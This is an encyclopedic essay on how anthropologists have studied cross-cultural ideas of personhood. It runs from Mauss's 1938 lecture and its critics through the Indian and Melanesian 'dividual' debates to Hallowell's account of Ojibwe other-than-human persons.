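# Cross-cultural variation in who and what counts as a person

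## The terms person, self and individual, and where the question began

Personhood is the condition of counting as someone rather than something, and it is not the same as being human. In a number of societies, an unnamed newborn is human but not yet a person. Among the Tallensi of northern Ghana, people who have died and joined the ancestors are more fully persons than they were in life. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person.

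Anthropologists have done most of the work on such cases, with help from historians, lawyers and philosophers. They have not always meant the same thing by their main terms.

### The vocabulary

A human being is a member of the biological species, regardless of what others think of them. "Individual", "self" and "person" are harder to distinguish because people can use them interchangeably in everyday English. The anthropologist Grace Harris tried to define them in a 1989 article, summarised in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1989*. For Harris, the individual is a single member of the human kind. The self is a locus of experience, including the experience of being someone in particular. The person is an agent in society who "authors conduct construed as action".

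The word "construed" matters because a slap, unlike the mere behaviour of an arm jerking in sleep, is an action only if other people read it as one and hold somebody answerable for it. Being a person in this sense therefore depends partly on a community's judgement, whereas being a member of the species does not. Harris thought that people everywhere use some local version of all three concepts. She argued that every culture credits normal humans past early childhood with some privileged knowledge of their own experiences and a sense of continuing through them. People could not hold one another to account for past actions if selves did not persist.

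Harris uses "individual" to mean a human being. The word also has a narrower and more useful sense, which owes much to the French anthropologist Louis Dumont. Emile Tsékénis explains in *Exploring the production of knowledge on African realities* that Dumont distinguished two meanings of the word. One is the subject who speaks, thinks and wills, and who exists in every society. The other is the independent, autonomous moral being whom modern Western societies value most highly. In the narrower sense, an individual is a person conceived as a bounded, indivisible unit, an idea that Clifford Geertz later called peculiar among the world's cultures.

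That leaves "person" for any being that a community treats as someone. Harris's formula about authoring conduct does not mention species, so it can include ancestors, who in many places are believed to send illness or good harvests. It fits rivers less well, because few lawyers would attribute conduct to a river.

### Criteria and extension

People who disagree about persons may disagree about the criteria for being a person or about which beings meet them. The Royal Anthropological Institute's teaching paper *Being Human Does Not Make You a Person* (2023) uses terms familiar to philosophers for this distinction. The criteria are the "sense" of the word "person", and the class of beings that meet them is its "reference", also called its extension.

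Descartes held that a person must have a mind or soul and that animals have none. Someone who replies that apes can reason may accept his criterion and dispute only the facts. The villagers whom the anthropologist Brian Morris studied in Malawi used a different criterion. For them, a person had to belong to a moral community. They regarded animals as kin and credited them with consciousness, agency and social life, though to a lesser degree than humans. But a human who was isolated, ungenerous and had a "bad heart" was not a real person to them and might be called a witch. No discovery about minds could settle this disagreement with Descartes, since the villagers did not think that witches lacked minds. Philosophers dispute whether people with such different criteria have two conceptions of one concept or two concepts.

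### Three questions behind one word

The Malawian material also suggests that a community's talk of persons may be answering any of three questions.

- Which beings are minded agents, able to perceive, want and act?
- Who has standing, meaning a recognised place in the community that carries claims on others, duties to them, or both?
- What does a person consist of?

A being can be thought to have a mind without having social or legal standing, and the reverse is also possible. The villagers Morris described regarded baboons as agents with minds but did not count them as members of the village. A witch loses standing but is still thought to have a mind. A river may hold legal rights even if no legislator who voted for them believes that it wants anything. A master who denies that a slave is a person still gives the slave orders, and so assumes that the slave understands them.

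Beliefs about what a person is composed of also vary independently. According to Morris, people in Malawi hold that a human being has no soul of his or her own but embodies the spirit of an ancestor, usually a grandparent of the same sex. Another people could agree with them completely about who has a mind and who has standing, yet believe that God makes a new soul for every child.

So a report that some people "regard baboons as persons", or "do not regard newborns as persons", is hard to use if it doesn't specify whether it concerns minds, standing or ingredients, because evidence on one is weak evidence on the others.

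### Mauss's lecture of 1938

The modern study of the subject started with *A Category of the Human Mind*, a lecture that the French sociologist Marcel Mauss (1938) gave in French to a British audience. Mauss was the nephew and student of Émile Durkheim, and had spent decades working with Durkheim's circle on the social history of what they called categories. These are ideas, such as cause, time and space, that organise all our thinking and seem innate. The circle tried to find a social history behind each one, and Mauss's lecture did this for the idea of the person.

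Mauss left what he took to be universal to psychologists and linguists. In the translation printed in *The Category of the Person* (Carrithers, Collins and Lukes 1985), he says it is plain that every human being has been aware of his or her own body and individuality. He also did not claim that any language had lacked a way to express "I". He studied the notion of the self that people in different ages have formed, and how it changed with their law, religion, customs and social structure. Tsékénis distinguishes three layers in this account: the sense of self and some concept of the person, which are both universal, and the category of the self, which belongs only to the modern West. In that category, the concept of the person becomes the main idea by which a society defines a human being.

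Mauss began with the Zuni, a Pueblo people of the American Southwest, drawing on reports by Frank Hamilton Cushing, whom the Zuni had initiated. Each clan owned a limited stock of names, which it gave to children more as titles than as labels. The names referred to parts of the clan's totem animal, and each part had a direction and a rank. The right arm or leg went with the north and came first in honour, and the left went with the west and came second. The two feet, the head and the tail followed, and the heart or navel, at the centre, was both first and last. Kinship terms also marked rank. A Zuni could not say just "brother", only "elder brother" or "younger brother", and the choice depended on the ranking of the speakers' clans as well as on age. Cushing thought this system made mistakes in the order of a procession impossible.

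Mauss concluded that a Zuni clan consisted of a fixed set of roles, each of which he called a *personnage*. The holder of a role wore its mask, carried its title, danced the part, and would reappear on earth in a descendant with the same name and rights. Mauss thought these roles already contained something of the idea of the person, though the person was still absorbed in the clan.

He found the same problem of name, social position and birthright among the Kwakiutl of the Northwest Coast, especially for nobles. They exchanged ranks, dances and privileges along with goods. Even dishes and copper plates bore crests and counted as part of their owner. He added evidence from Australia and inferred that a very large group of societies had arrived at the idea of the role and gone no further.

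Mauss placed the turning point in Rome. He supposed that the early Romans too had masks, names and individual rights to rituals, in passages that the classicist Florence Dupont (2018) quotes and attacks in *Comment Marcel Mauss croyait à l’origine romaine de la Civilisation*. The Latin *persona* meant a mask, and the important change came when the word came to mean an abstract category of law instead of a material mask. Mauss guessed that sons acquired a *persona* while their fathers still lived, and that the revolt of the plebeians, the commoners, then helped to extend it to every free man of Rome, leaving only slaves without one.

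The Stoics gave the legal person a moral side, and Christians then made this moral person into a metaphysical entity, the soul, which was a rational, indivisible and individual substance. The religious sects of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries contributed ideas of individual liberty and conscience. Kant then made individual consciousness and the sacred character of the human person the condition of practical reason. For Mauss, the last step came when Fichte made the self the condition of consciousness and science also, so that every act of consciousness was an act of a self. Mauss thought this idea of the self was recent and fragile, and warned that it needed defending.

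### Objections to the Roman stage and to the sequence

Dupont finds almost nothing in the Roman part of Mauss's account that a historian could accept. The French word *masque* translates two Latin words. A *persona* was an actor's mask, while the ancestor masks that noble families displayed at funerals were always called *imagines*. Mauss needed an ancestral *persona* for his argument and merged the two. He cited the Hirpi Sorani, families from near Rome who walked over hot coals each year, as an example of a Roman clan ritual with masks, but their rite involved no masks. Mauss's chronology is also doubtful. Roman private law goes back to the Twelve Tables of about 450 BC, and masked tragedy reached Rome from Greece in 240 BC, so the legal use of *persona* may well be older than the theatrical one.

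The slave is the worst case for Mauss's account. He quoted a Latin tag, *servus personam non habet*, as if it meant that a slave has no personality, but it is a fragment of a sentence about legal procedure. The full sentence means that a slave cannot appear in court and so cannot have a representative in a lawsuit, though he may have one for business. The jurist Gaius, setting out the law of persons, divided all human beings into free and slave, which puts slaves among the *personae*. Dupont reads the Roman *persona* as a role that somebody took up in a legal action, much as an actor takes a part in a play. That reading keeps a link between persons and roles, but it removes the evolution from ancestral mask to bearer of rights, on which Mauss's whole lecture depends.

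Dupont acknowledges that Mauss was addressing a wide public in 1938, when totalitarian movements were denying the person in the name of race or class. This explains why Mauss's history was hasty, but it does not make the history correct.

Other critics have challenged the direction of development that Mauss describes. The anthropologist Wendy James, in *Mauss and the Tortoise's Predicament*, her review of the 1985 volume, calls his history an optimistic account of progress that leaves out the rougher side. Mauss cites the Declaration of the Rights of Man but never mentions the French Revolution. His evidence also leaves out people who don't fit his sequence. Mark Elvin pointed to the radical individualism of the ancient Chinese thinker Yang Zhu, and to Wang Yangming, whose view of the mind was somewhat like the one Mauss attributed only to the European Enlightenment. Arnaldo Momigliano pointed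 to Greek biography. Godfrey Lienhardt retold a West African tale which shows that its tellers have a notion of inner life. In it, a king awards the dancing prize to the tortoise because its dance is entirely inside it and only the king can see it.

Mauss's defenders can point out that, in the lecture, he never denied that Chinese poets or African storytellers had a sense of self. He said that only the modern West made the self the idea by which a whole society defines a human being, and one philosopher or folk tale does not refute that. Dumont, even more carefully, holds that all societies have both individualistic and relational ideas of the person but differ in which they rank higher. James herself grants that pre-modern law lacks the category of the self, but she denies that morality must follow law. She expects to find notions of moral agency almost everywhere, and to find that people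 can translate them for each other.

The answer works, but it turns a bold claim about what people could conceive into a claim about which of their ideas mattered most, which is much harder to check. Michael Carrithers's objection also still holds. Mauss excluded inner experience at the outset, then let it back in when he reached modern Europe. He was comparing the public roles of the Zuni with the private consciousness of Europeans, a contrast that would appear between any two societies, or within a single one. Most anthropologists have since dropped Mauss's sequence but kept his premise that ideas of the person have a history.

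### How ethnographers find out

Mauss worked from other people's reports and from museum displays. Later anthropologists have mostly had to question and observe people themselves. Morris, puzzled that Malawians kept speaking of baboons as if they were human, asked what the difference was. According to the Royal Anthropological Institute's retelling, he was told that he sometimes talked like a child, and that baboons have tails. His hosts had never confused the two species, but a list of their remarks about baboons would not have shown this.

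Different research methods produce different kinds of findings. Tsékénis notes that in Africa, French researchers such as Marcel Griaule, who worked among the Dogon of Mali, looked for intellectual coherence and symbolic meaning, while British researchers watched ritual and daily practice and related both to social structure. Meyer Fortes used the British approach when he concluded that, for the Tallensi, a person is complete only at death. A learned elder's system may be more orderly than anything his neighbours believe, but researchers who observe rites have to supply much of the theory themselves. Harris also cautioned that "person" can mean either a people's own concept or the observer's construct, and that writers shift between the two.

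Accounts of the person also depend on whom the ethnographer asks. In a close reading of Mauss, N. J. Allen noticed that some members of a clan would have had no role to play, because they were female, too young or too old, or because there were not enough names to go round. Allen suspected that they were persons to a lesser degree. James observes that ethnographers rarely recorded what these people themselves thought about this.

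## Whether persons are bounded individuals or made of relations

In *From the Native's Point of View*, Geertz (1974), an American anthropologist who had done fieldwork in Java, Bali and Morocco, advised ethnographers against trying to learn what other people take a person to be by imagining being one of them. He thought that Western researchers who relied on empathy brought in their own idea of the person. They pictured a "bounded, unique, more or less integrated motivational and cognitive universe" that has its own feelings and judgement and is separate from other people and from its surroundings. Geertz called this "a rather peculiar idea within the context of the world's cultures".

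Many writers have since quoted the phrase, often to support the stronger claim that people outside the West think of persons as made of their relations with others. Geertz himself made the weaker claim that every society has some conception of a human individual, as opposed to a rock, an animal, a rainstorm or a god, and that only the content of this conception varies. For example, some people believe that persons dart about at night in the shape of fireflies, or that a person shares the fate of a particular animal and falls ill when it does.

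Geertz's fullest example came from a poor inland town in Java, where he lived in the 1950s. People there divided human life into *batin*, the flow of inner feeling, and *lair*, outward speech and movement. Neither word meant a soul or a body. The Javanese thought feelings were at root the same in everyone, so a person's inner life did not make him or her distinctive. They tried to make both realms smooth, using meditation for the inner one and elaborate etiquette for the outer one. Geertz knew a young man who, after his wife suddenly died, greeted everyone with a set smile and tried to even out his emotions through mystical techniques.

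Geertz found that people in Bali placed one another by birth order, kinship, caste and sex, with a separate set of titles for each. The Balinese treated these positions as permanent and the particular people who filled them as incidental.

Geertz worked from words, titles and manners, which are good evidence of how people present themselves to each other but weaker evidence of what they experience. The Javanese widower had to work hard to calm his grief, and he presumably experienced it as his own.

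### From ethnography to psychology

In *Does the Concept of the Person Vary Cross-Culturally?* (1984), Shweder and Bourne tried to measure the difference by asking 17 people in Chicago and 70 in Bhubaneswar, in the Indian state of Orissa, to describe people they knew. An American might call a neighbour friendly, whereas an Oriya might mention that she brings cakes on festival days. About 46 per cent of the Americans' phrases named a trait without context, compared with about 20 per cent of the Oriyas'.

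Shweder and Bourne interpreted this as a sign of two ways of thinking about persons, which they called egocentric and sociocentric. In sociocentric thought, as they described it, the situation determines whether an action is right, people do not separate the moral agent from his or her social position, and the individual is not inherently worthy of respect.

The way people describe their acquaintances is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. Someone who mentions a neighbour's cakes may also think that the neighbour is kind. Context-free traits were also a minority of the phrases in both groups, at less than half for the Americans and a fifth for the Oriyas.

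In *Culture and the Self* (1991), the social psychologists Markus and Kitayama went further, arguing that Americans see the self as independent, whereas people in Japan and many other places see it as interdependent and include others within its boundaries. As examples, they described a Texas company that asked employees to look in the mirror before work and say "I am beautiful" a hundred times, and a Japanese supermarket in New Jersey that had its staff hold hands and tell each other that "he" or "she is beautiful". They quoted Geertz's phrase with approval.

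Later surveys gave this only partial support. Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002), in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, pooled many studies and found that European Americans generally valued personal independence more than other groups did and felt less duty to their in-groups. But they were not more individualistic than African Americans or Latinos, and not less collectivistic than Japanese or Koreans. The Japanese result is a problem for Markus and Kitayama, since Japan was their main contrast with America. Still, a questionnaire about independence and duty measures what people value, and two peoples could value independence equally while disagreeing about what a person is.

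### Spiro's objections

Markus and Kitayama's article provoked a response from the anthropologist Melford Spiro, who had worked on the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, in Burma and among Palestinians. In *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar"?*, Spiro (1993) first argued that anthropologists had studied ideas of the person in only a small fraction of human societies, so nobody could say which ideas were peculiar. He also objected that calling the Western conception peculiar implied there were just two types, a Western one and another that everyone else shared.

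*A Cross-cultural Perspective on Personhood* compares central African with Japanese views, finds that they share some fundamental attributes, and concludes that most of the world shares these too and that the modern West is the exception. Geertz avoided lumping non-Western views together like this. He said that Java, Bali and Morocco differed from one another as dramatically as they did from the West.

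Spiro also complained that hardly anyone defined "self". He counted at least seven meanings in use:

- the whole person, body included
- a culture's conception of that person
- a culture's conception of a soul or ego inside the person
- someone's own idea of such an ego as the source of their actions and feelings
- personality
- the awareness of being separate and different from others
- a person's mental picture of himself or herself

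One researcher might analyse a people's religious symbols and report that they have a distinct self, while another watches a second people's behaviour and reports that they lack one. The two peoples might not differ, because the researchers used different methods to study different things.

Spiro then asked what it could mean for other people to be inside the boundaries of someone's self. If the self is the body, believers in spirit possession do think that others can enter it, but so, in a sense, does anyone who believes in germs. If it is a mental picture of oneself, a person who could not keep it separate from his pictures of others would be seriously ill by the standards of modern psychiatry. If it is an inner "I", people who included others in it could hardly tell themselves apart from other people. Spiro agreed with William James and the anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell that no human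 society could work if its members could not make this distinction, and he noted that all languages distinguish the speaker from the person spoken to.

Markus and Kitayama can reply that they meant something weaker, for example that many people think first of their relationships when they describe or judge themselves. This claim is reasonable, but it concerns attention and values and doesn't depend on the idea of a self with other people inside it.

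Spiro's own counterexample was Burma. Burmese Buddhists believe that a person's present and future lives result only from that person's own intentional deeds. Most also hoped to go on living as themselves in more pleasant rebirths, despite the Buddhist doctrine that there is no self. Spiro asked why, if they thought that others were part of them, they accepted no responsibility for what those others did.

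The Burmese case shows that a non-Western people can hold each person solely responsible for their own actions, but it does not show what they think a person consists of. An English court likewise holds a murderer alone responsible for the crime, although everybody knows that the murderer's body came from two parents. Spiro's argument is therefore stronger against the psychologists than against the anthropologists of India and Melanesia, who were mainly concerned with what goes into a person and what comes out.

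### Marriott's dividual

In 1976 McKim Marriott, an anthropologist of India, proposed that South Asians think of the person as "dividual", or divisible. He wrote that dividual persons "absorb heterogeneous material influences" and must also give out particles of their own "coded substances", which may then reproduce something of their nature in other people (quoted in the blog series *Kula Bodies*).

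The term "coded substance" comes from David Schneider's analysis of American kinship, as Nakazora (2016) explains in *The Lateral Development of the "Dividual" in Anthropology*. Schneider divided kinship into substance, such as the blood that relatives share, and code, the rules for how relatives should treat each other. Americans can separate the two, since a man may neglect his brother and still be related to him. Marriott thought that in India the code was in the substance, so anything that altered a person's body also altered how that person was disposed to behave. People passed on these substance-codes through food, sexual fluids and even everyday conversation.

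On Marriott's account, when a cook handles rice and boils it in water from her own pot, something of her enters the food, including the way of life proper to her caste. A guest who eats the rice takes this into his own body and becomes slightly more like her. A Brahman would traditionally refuse boiled rice from a cook of much lower caste, yet might accept raw grain from her, because uncooked food takes on less of the giver. People who regularly eat together come to share a nature, so someone who wants to preserve his own has to be careful about what he takes in. Marriott used such exchanges to criticise Dumont, who had explained caste by a rigid opposition between purity and impurity.

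Parry (1986), in *The Gift, the Indian Gift and the 'Indian Gift'*, showed that the Hindu law of the gift is inconsistent with Mauss's general theory, in which a present contains something of the giver and therefore calls for a return. A Hindu religious gift also contains something of the giver, but the priest who accepts it must not return it, because donors believe that it takes away their sins and that returning it would bring them back.

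The objection to Marriott is that a theory about substances may explain little about how people live. *Debating Self, Identity, and Culture in Anthropology* (Sökefeld 1999) cites Mattison Mines, who studied public and private life in Tamil Nadu and found that social life there required individuality and personality, even if Tamils conceive of them differently from Westerners. Ernestine McHugh reached a similar conclusion about the Gurung of Nepal. Other scholars, including some Indian ones, still hold that India has no bounded individuals.

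Sökefeld did his own fieldwork in Gilgit, a town in northern Pakistan where Shiites and Sunnis had been fighting on and off since 1975. They had stopped marrying each other and had almost entirely stopped eating together, especially when there was meat. Muslims may eat only meat that other Muslims have slaughtered, so refusing a neighbour's meat implied that he was an infidel. The people of Gilgit did regard infidels as impure, but they were arguing about who counted as a Muslim. An observer who saw only the refused meals might miss this and suppose that they feared each other's substances.

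Many families in Gilgit had members on both sides of the sectarian fighting because of earlier marriages. They had to choose between loyalty to their sect and care for their relatives, and sometimes they tried to manage both. Sökefeld argues that their relationships alone can't explain how they coped, because those relationships conflicted, so there had to be a self that reflected on them and acted. His argument is compatible with Marriott's claim that persons consist of substances from others, but not with the claim that they consist of nothing else.

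### A pig in Hagen

Marriott's word became much better known when Strathern (1988) applied it to Melanesia, the region of the Pacific that includes Papua New Guinea and Vanuatu, in *The Gender of the Gift*. She wrote that Melanesians conceive of persons as dividuals as much as individuals. Westerners tend to imagine that individuals exist first and then form relationships, while the Melanesians she describes assume that relationships come first and produce persons, each of whom contains those relationships in miniature. In this view, a child combines what its parents and their relatives have put into it, and its identity belongs to none of them alone.

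Strathern had done fieldwork in Hagen, in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, where the way people raise pigs illustrates her account. A husband clears a garden on his clan's land. His wife plants it, tends it and feeds some of the crop to the pigs. Relatives on both sides also have claims because of earlier gifts and debts. Each pig is thus the work of several people, and neither spouse can claim sole ownership against the other.

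The husband then takes a fat pig for *moka*, a system of ceremonial exchange in which men give pigs and shells to partners who must later make a return. His wife may scream her objections as he leads it away. On the ceremonial ground the pig counts as his alone, and he makes a name for himself by giving it. Strathern claims that the pig is the part of him that he has invested in this partnership, not merely a symbol of him, and that he detaches it and his partner absorbs it. She calls a person who can dispose of parts like this "partible". The partner sees the pig as an animal he will one day have to match, and does not think about who fed it.

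The wife still has her claim at home. Her husband must give her pork when someone at the end of the chain of exchanges kills the pigs, or replace her pig when live ones come back. She does not share in the reputation he has gained.

A man in Hagen can be an individual only for a time and in relation to certain people. He and his wife are the two makers of the pig, but with other men he sets aside what he owes her and acts as a single, wholly male person. This is the gender that the title of Strathern's book refers to. Women do something similar with gardens. While a crop is in the ground, it belongs to the woman who planted it, and her husband would never take any of it. Once she has harvested it, people remember that he prepared the soil, and he can claim his share.

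Shells can also be parts of persons. Strathern draws on Debbora Battaglia's work on the island of Sabarl, where people regard ceremonial axes and shell necklaces as images of relationships. The "elbow" of the axe represents a turning point in a person's relations with their father's kin. As Graeber (2001) understands the underlying principle in *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value*, it would never occur to a Melanesian that she had a right to define herself or the products of her work, because their value exists only in someone else's eyes.

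Yet the people of Hagen believe that everyone has a mind hidden in the chest. Nobody can use another person's mind, so anyone who wants help has to appeal to it. A child shows that its mind is growing when it begins to see its duties to others. These persons are composite in what made them and in what they can give away, but by Strathern's own account they also have private minds of roughly the kind that Spiro thought all human beings recognise.

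Whether persons are bounded or relational matters when people argue about fairness. The anthropologist Lisette Josephides held that talk of husbands and wives looking after each other conceals how men take the pigs that women have raised. Strathern replied that Josephides was assuming a Western idea of ownership, in which a person's work naturally belongs to her until somebody takes it. Jolly (1992), in *Partible Persons and Multiple Authors*, was not persuaded. On Pentecost Island in Vanuatu, she had found that people readily acknowledge women's work on yams and pigs but value it less than men's, and treat the goods as male when they exchange them. People can therefore produce something together without being equal partners. Jolly's evidence suggests that a theory of what persons are made of does not settle what claims they have on one another.

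### Fractal, permeable and partible persons

Strathern also denied that Melanesians think of society as something larger than the persons in it. A clan that acts together appears as one man, and one man contains a whole network of relations. In 1991 Roy Wagner, who had worked among the Daribi of Papua New Guinea, called this a "fractal person", after the geometrical shapes that show the same pattern at every scale. For example, a woman consists of relations to her father's kin and her mother's kin, and her lineage consists of ties to other lineages through marriage and birth. Neither the woman nor the lineage is a basic unit from which everything else is built.

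Cecilia Busby, who had lived in a fishing community in Kerala, in southern India, doubted that the Indian and Melanesian dividuals were the same. In 1997 she proposed calling persons in Kerala "permeable". A body there is whole and has a definite sex, but its substances flow into other people, as when a mother feeds a child or a couple have sex. These substances still belong to the nature of the person they came from. The Melanesian person, by contrast, is partible and has internal divisions. A man there contains female parts that came from others, and what he gives away embodies a relationship more than his own nature.

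On Busby's account, the guest who ate the boiled rice has absorbed some of the cook's substance, whereas the moka partner has received part of a relationship. The contrast is useful because it divides the single non-Western type that Spiro objected to. It also implies that Indian persons are closer to Western individuals than Marriott allowed, since they are whole, have a fixed sex, and differ mainly in how much passes through their boundaries.

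### Whether the contrast with the West holds

Jolly thought that Strathern had exaggerated the contrast between Melanesia and the West. Western philosophy may describe people as self-contained owners of themselves, but in daily life Westerners often see each other as products of their relationships and act because others have prompted them to. Jolly also cited Nicholas Thomas, who had argued that Pacific islanders exchanged detachable commodities long before Europeans arrived. Europeans and islanders have influenced each other ever since, and a scheme that assigns gifts to one side and commodities to the other omits this history.

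Edward LiPuma, who worked among the Maring of Papua New Guinea, reached a similar view. *Kula Bodies* reproduces a table, based on his work, in which Western persons are distinct from the relations that unite them, while Melanesian persons are compound and plural. But LiPuma held that everyone is both dividual and individual, and that societies differ in which side they emphasize, so he did not think the table divided humanity into two kinds. Like Dumont's similar view, this is hard to test because it is unclear what evidence would count against it.

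Many ethnographers of Melanesia describe Christianity as relentlessly individualistic, since God judges each soul separately. Mosko (2015), in *Unbecoming individuals*, argues that Christians are dividuals too, and that this was as true of the early church and of Luther and Calvin as it is of Melanesian converts. On his account, believers detach something of themselves as a gift to God and take in something of God in return. What looks like individuality is one moment in a longer cycle of exchange, much as it is for a Hagen man on the ceremonial ground. Mosko still contrasts the Christian with the self-owning individual of modern secular society.

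If Mosko is right, the distinction between individuals and dividuals does not match the one between Western and non-Western people. But a concept that fits Calvin as well as someone giving pigs in Hagen may be too broad to tell us much about either. People everywhere have relatives who help make them who they are, and Schram (2015) reports in *A society divided* that Marshall Sahlins worried anthropologists were confusing personhood with kinship. Sahlins thought this confusion was why the dividual was "threatening to become a universal form of pre-modern subjectivity."

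Strathern's defenders think that such criticism mistakes the kind of claim she was making. James Weiner, whom Schram quotes, said that she compared how Western and Melanesian people make their relations visible, not the relations themselves. Strathern had warned in the book that the contrast between "us" and "them" was a deliberate fiction, and that she did not mean that a society the reverse of the West exists. In her reply to Jolly and two other reviewers, Strathern (1992) explained that she had tried to imagine what an indigenous "analysis" of social life might look like. She used the "gift economy" as a device to expose assumptions that anthropologists had taken from a world of commodities.

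This answers Spiro, who was writing about psychology. Melanesians can tell themselves from their neighbours, but that is no objection to a claim about how they explain where pigs, children and reputations come from. However, writers who accept this answer can't cite Strathern as evidence that Melanesians experience themselves as less separate than other people, though many have done so. She did attribute a theory of social action to Melanesians, based on their artefacts, symbols and acts. Whether they hold it is a factual question, and she conceded in 1992 that the book had not been explicit enough about how she interpreted that evidence. Anthropologists have not settled the matter, and *Gender, Sociality, and the Person* (2023), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, still treats the dividual as a subject of debate.

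### Two mourning feasts in Auhelawa

Schram did fieldwork in Auhelawa, on Normanby Island in Papua New Guinea, where people disagree about which kind of person they are dealing with. The community consists of about thirty matrilineages, groups whose members trace descent through women. There are two ways to mourn a death. In *bwabwale*, the older custom, the dead person's lineage receives pigs and yams from other lineages, especially from the children of its own men. The givers may not eat any of what they bring, and the hosts must later repay it exactly. The ban on sharing divides the mourners into two sides that need each other. It can even apply to cooking pots. Schram's adoptive mother cooked for her hosts in their saucepans, because her own would have become forbidden to her if she had used them.

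The alternative is *masele*, which means "light" and recalls the Auhelawa's conversion to Christianity in the early twentieth century. Everybody prays and eats together, without debts or taboos, as a congregation of similar individuals. People in Auhelawa talk as if a lineage simply chose one custom or the other.

In August 2004 a Catholic woman died, and her eldest son, a prosperous storekeeper, decided on masele, with prayers, a burial and a common meal, followed by another small meal on the Monday. Some guests were already looking for signs of bwabwale. They pointed out to Schram which relatives were keeping respectfully quiet, and the gravediggers ate separately from everyone else. On the Monday a conch sounded down the road, and a large group of men from another lineage marched in with a pig, baskets of yams and a long pole hung with ceremonial yams. They planted the pole in the middle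 of the village. When Schram asked the son what was happening, he said, half joking, that he didn't know and was a bit scared. One of the visitors later said that "everything changed" when they arrived, because they were forcing the hosts to accept a gift and later repay it.

The storekeeper could not make his mother's mourners into a congregation just by calling them one. Others had to go along with him, and the men with the pig did not. This fits Strathern's idea that people need others to recognise what they are doing, but is hard to reconcile with the view that a whole society has one conception of the person. Schram concludes that "individual" and "dividual" name assumptions people can make about one another at particular moments. He sees no need to add a third type for people who mix the two.

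The second feast, in January 2006, was a memorial for several dead members of a lineage, including a Methodist pastor. The hosts had planned a shared meal, but while men were making a cement base for the pastor's headstone in the lineage's cemetery, some of the hosts and visitors argued about whether to allow gifts. The wooden frame for the cement then turned out to be too long for the grave, although the workmen had measured it carefully. Everyone agreed that the pastor's spirit was responsible. He had told his children before he died to remember him only with masele, and the quarrel had offended him. The next morning both sides went up to the cemetery and prayed to him, asking him to seek God's forgiveness for them. Then they finished the headstone and ate together as fellow Christians, obeying a dead man to whom each of them was related in a different way.

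## Animals, stones and spirits as persons

The people of Hagen, Kerala and Auhelawa disagreed with Westerners, and with each other, about what human persons are like. Many peoples also treat some animals, plants, stones or winds as persons. Anthropologists first explained this as a mistaken belief about souls, and later as a way of dealing with other beings.

Edward Tylor gave the first explanation in *Primitive Culture* (1871), where he called the belief animism. As Swancutt (2019) explains in *Animism*, Tylor thought that people came to believe in souls by reflecting on the difference between a living body and a corpse, and on the human shapes that appear in dreams. A Zulu man, for example, might dream that a dead ancestor had come to warn him of danger. If he believed that the ancestor had really visited him, he had reason to think that part of a human being can leave the body and outlast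 it. But people also dream of animals, plants and objects, so the same reasoning would lead them to attribute souls to these too, and eventually to see the world as full of spirits. Tylor believed that societies progress from such ideas towards science, so he regarded animism as an early error.

Anthropologists stopped believing in this ladder of progress in the early twentieth century, once they began doing their own fieldwork. Swancutt describes animism as a style of engaging with the world more than a doctrine. Graham Harvey, a scholar of religion, calls this approach the "new animism". Tylor was explaining what people think other beings consist of, while the newer writers are more interested in how people behave towards those beings, and so in whether the beings have standing.

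### Which stones are alive

The newer writers owe most to *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View*, in which Hallowell (1960) introduced the term "other-than-human persons". He had made seven summer visits in the 1930s and 1940 to Ojibwe hunters and fishers on the Berens River, which flows into Lake Winnipeg in Canada. Their chief, William Berens, was his guide and translator.

Ojibwe nouns fall into two grammatical classes, which Europeans named animate and inanimate. The animate class includes the words for people and animals, and also the words for the sun, thunder, stones, kettles, pipes and some trees. This grammar does not by itself show that the Ojibwe think kettles are alive. Hallowell found that speakers were not aware of the distinction and had no theory about it, much as French speakers have no theory about why a table is feminine. The linguist Joseph Greenberg thought that,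 apart from the words for persons and animals, most of the class could be defined only by grammar.

Hallowell asked an old man whether all the stones they could see were alive. The man thought for a long time and answered, "No! But some are." Żerkowski (2020) identifies him as Alex Keeper in *A. Irving Hallowell's research on the Ojibwe animism*.

Keeper had seen a big round stone move during a ceremony of the Midewiwin, a society of healers. His father, who was leading the ceremony, walked around the tent once or twice, went back to his place and began to sing. The stone then rolled around the tent along the same path. Keeper also gave Hallowell a smooth pebble and advised him to keep it in a tin box or it might "go". Chief Berens owned a boulder with contours like eyes and a mouth. When his great-grandfather tapped it with a new knife, it used to open its mouth and he would take out a small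 bag of medicine, but it no longer did this by Hallowell's time.

A stone could move without being a person. The Ojibwe credited the rolling stone's movement to the power of the man leading the ceremony, not to any decision by the stone. Another boulder came closer to being a person. A white trader dug it up in his potato patch and told John Duck, who led another ceremony, that it must belong to Duck's pavilion. Duck bent down and quietly asked the stone whether it had ever been there. According to Duck, it said no. Hallowell concluded only that Duck had treated this stone as if it were a person, not that the Ojibwe thought of stones in general as persons. He suggested that the grammar reflected a readiness to find life in certain kinds of things, and that people judged from experience whether a particular stone was alive.

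### Thunderbirds, bears and the evidence for them

The Ojibwe attributed thunder to great birds. This fitted what they could observe, because thunder in their region comes and goes with the migratory birds, starting in April, becoming most frequent in July and dying away in October. One afternoon, after a clap of thunder, an old man asked his wife, "Did you hear what was said?" and she replied that she hadn't caught it.

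Even so, the Ojibwe did not accept every report of a thunderbird. A boy of about twelve ran out during a storm and saw a strange bird lying on the rocks, but it had gone by the time his parents arrived. They doubted him because hardly anyone saw a thunderbird in this way. They accepted his story after a man who had dreamed of one confirmed the description. The Ojibwe met powerful other-than-human persons mostly in dreams, so a dreamer was a good witness. They used his dream to check a doubtful claim, although Tylor had thought that dreams led people into error.

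A person's appearance was also poor evidence of what it was. Hallowell inferred that every person, human or not, had an enduring inner part, with awareness, will and memory, and an outward form that could change. Changing form took great power, which human beings could get only from other-than-human persons. One man who was ill and suspected a sorcerer noticed that a bear kept coming to his camp at night. He went outside and shouted that he knew what it was trying to do and would retaliate in kind. The bear never returned. In Hallowell's view, the man was threatening a human being in the form of a bear.

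A hunter named Birchstick, by contrast, thought he was facing an ordinary bear. He shot at it and missed, and it charged him. He held it off with the butt of his gun and, remembering his father's advice that bears always understand what people tell them, told it to go away if it wanted to live. The bear let go of the gun and walked off. Hallowell thought Birchstick would have been as surprised as anyone if it had turned into a man.

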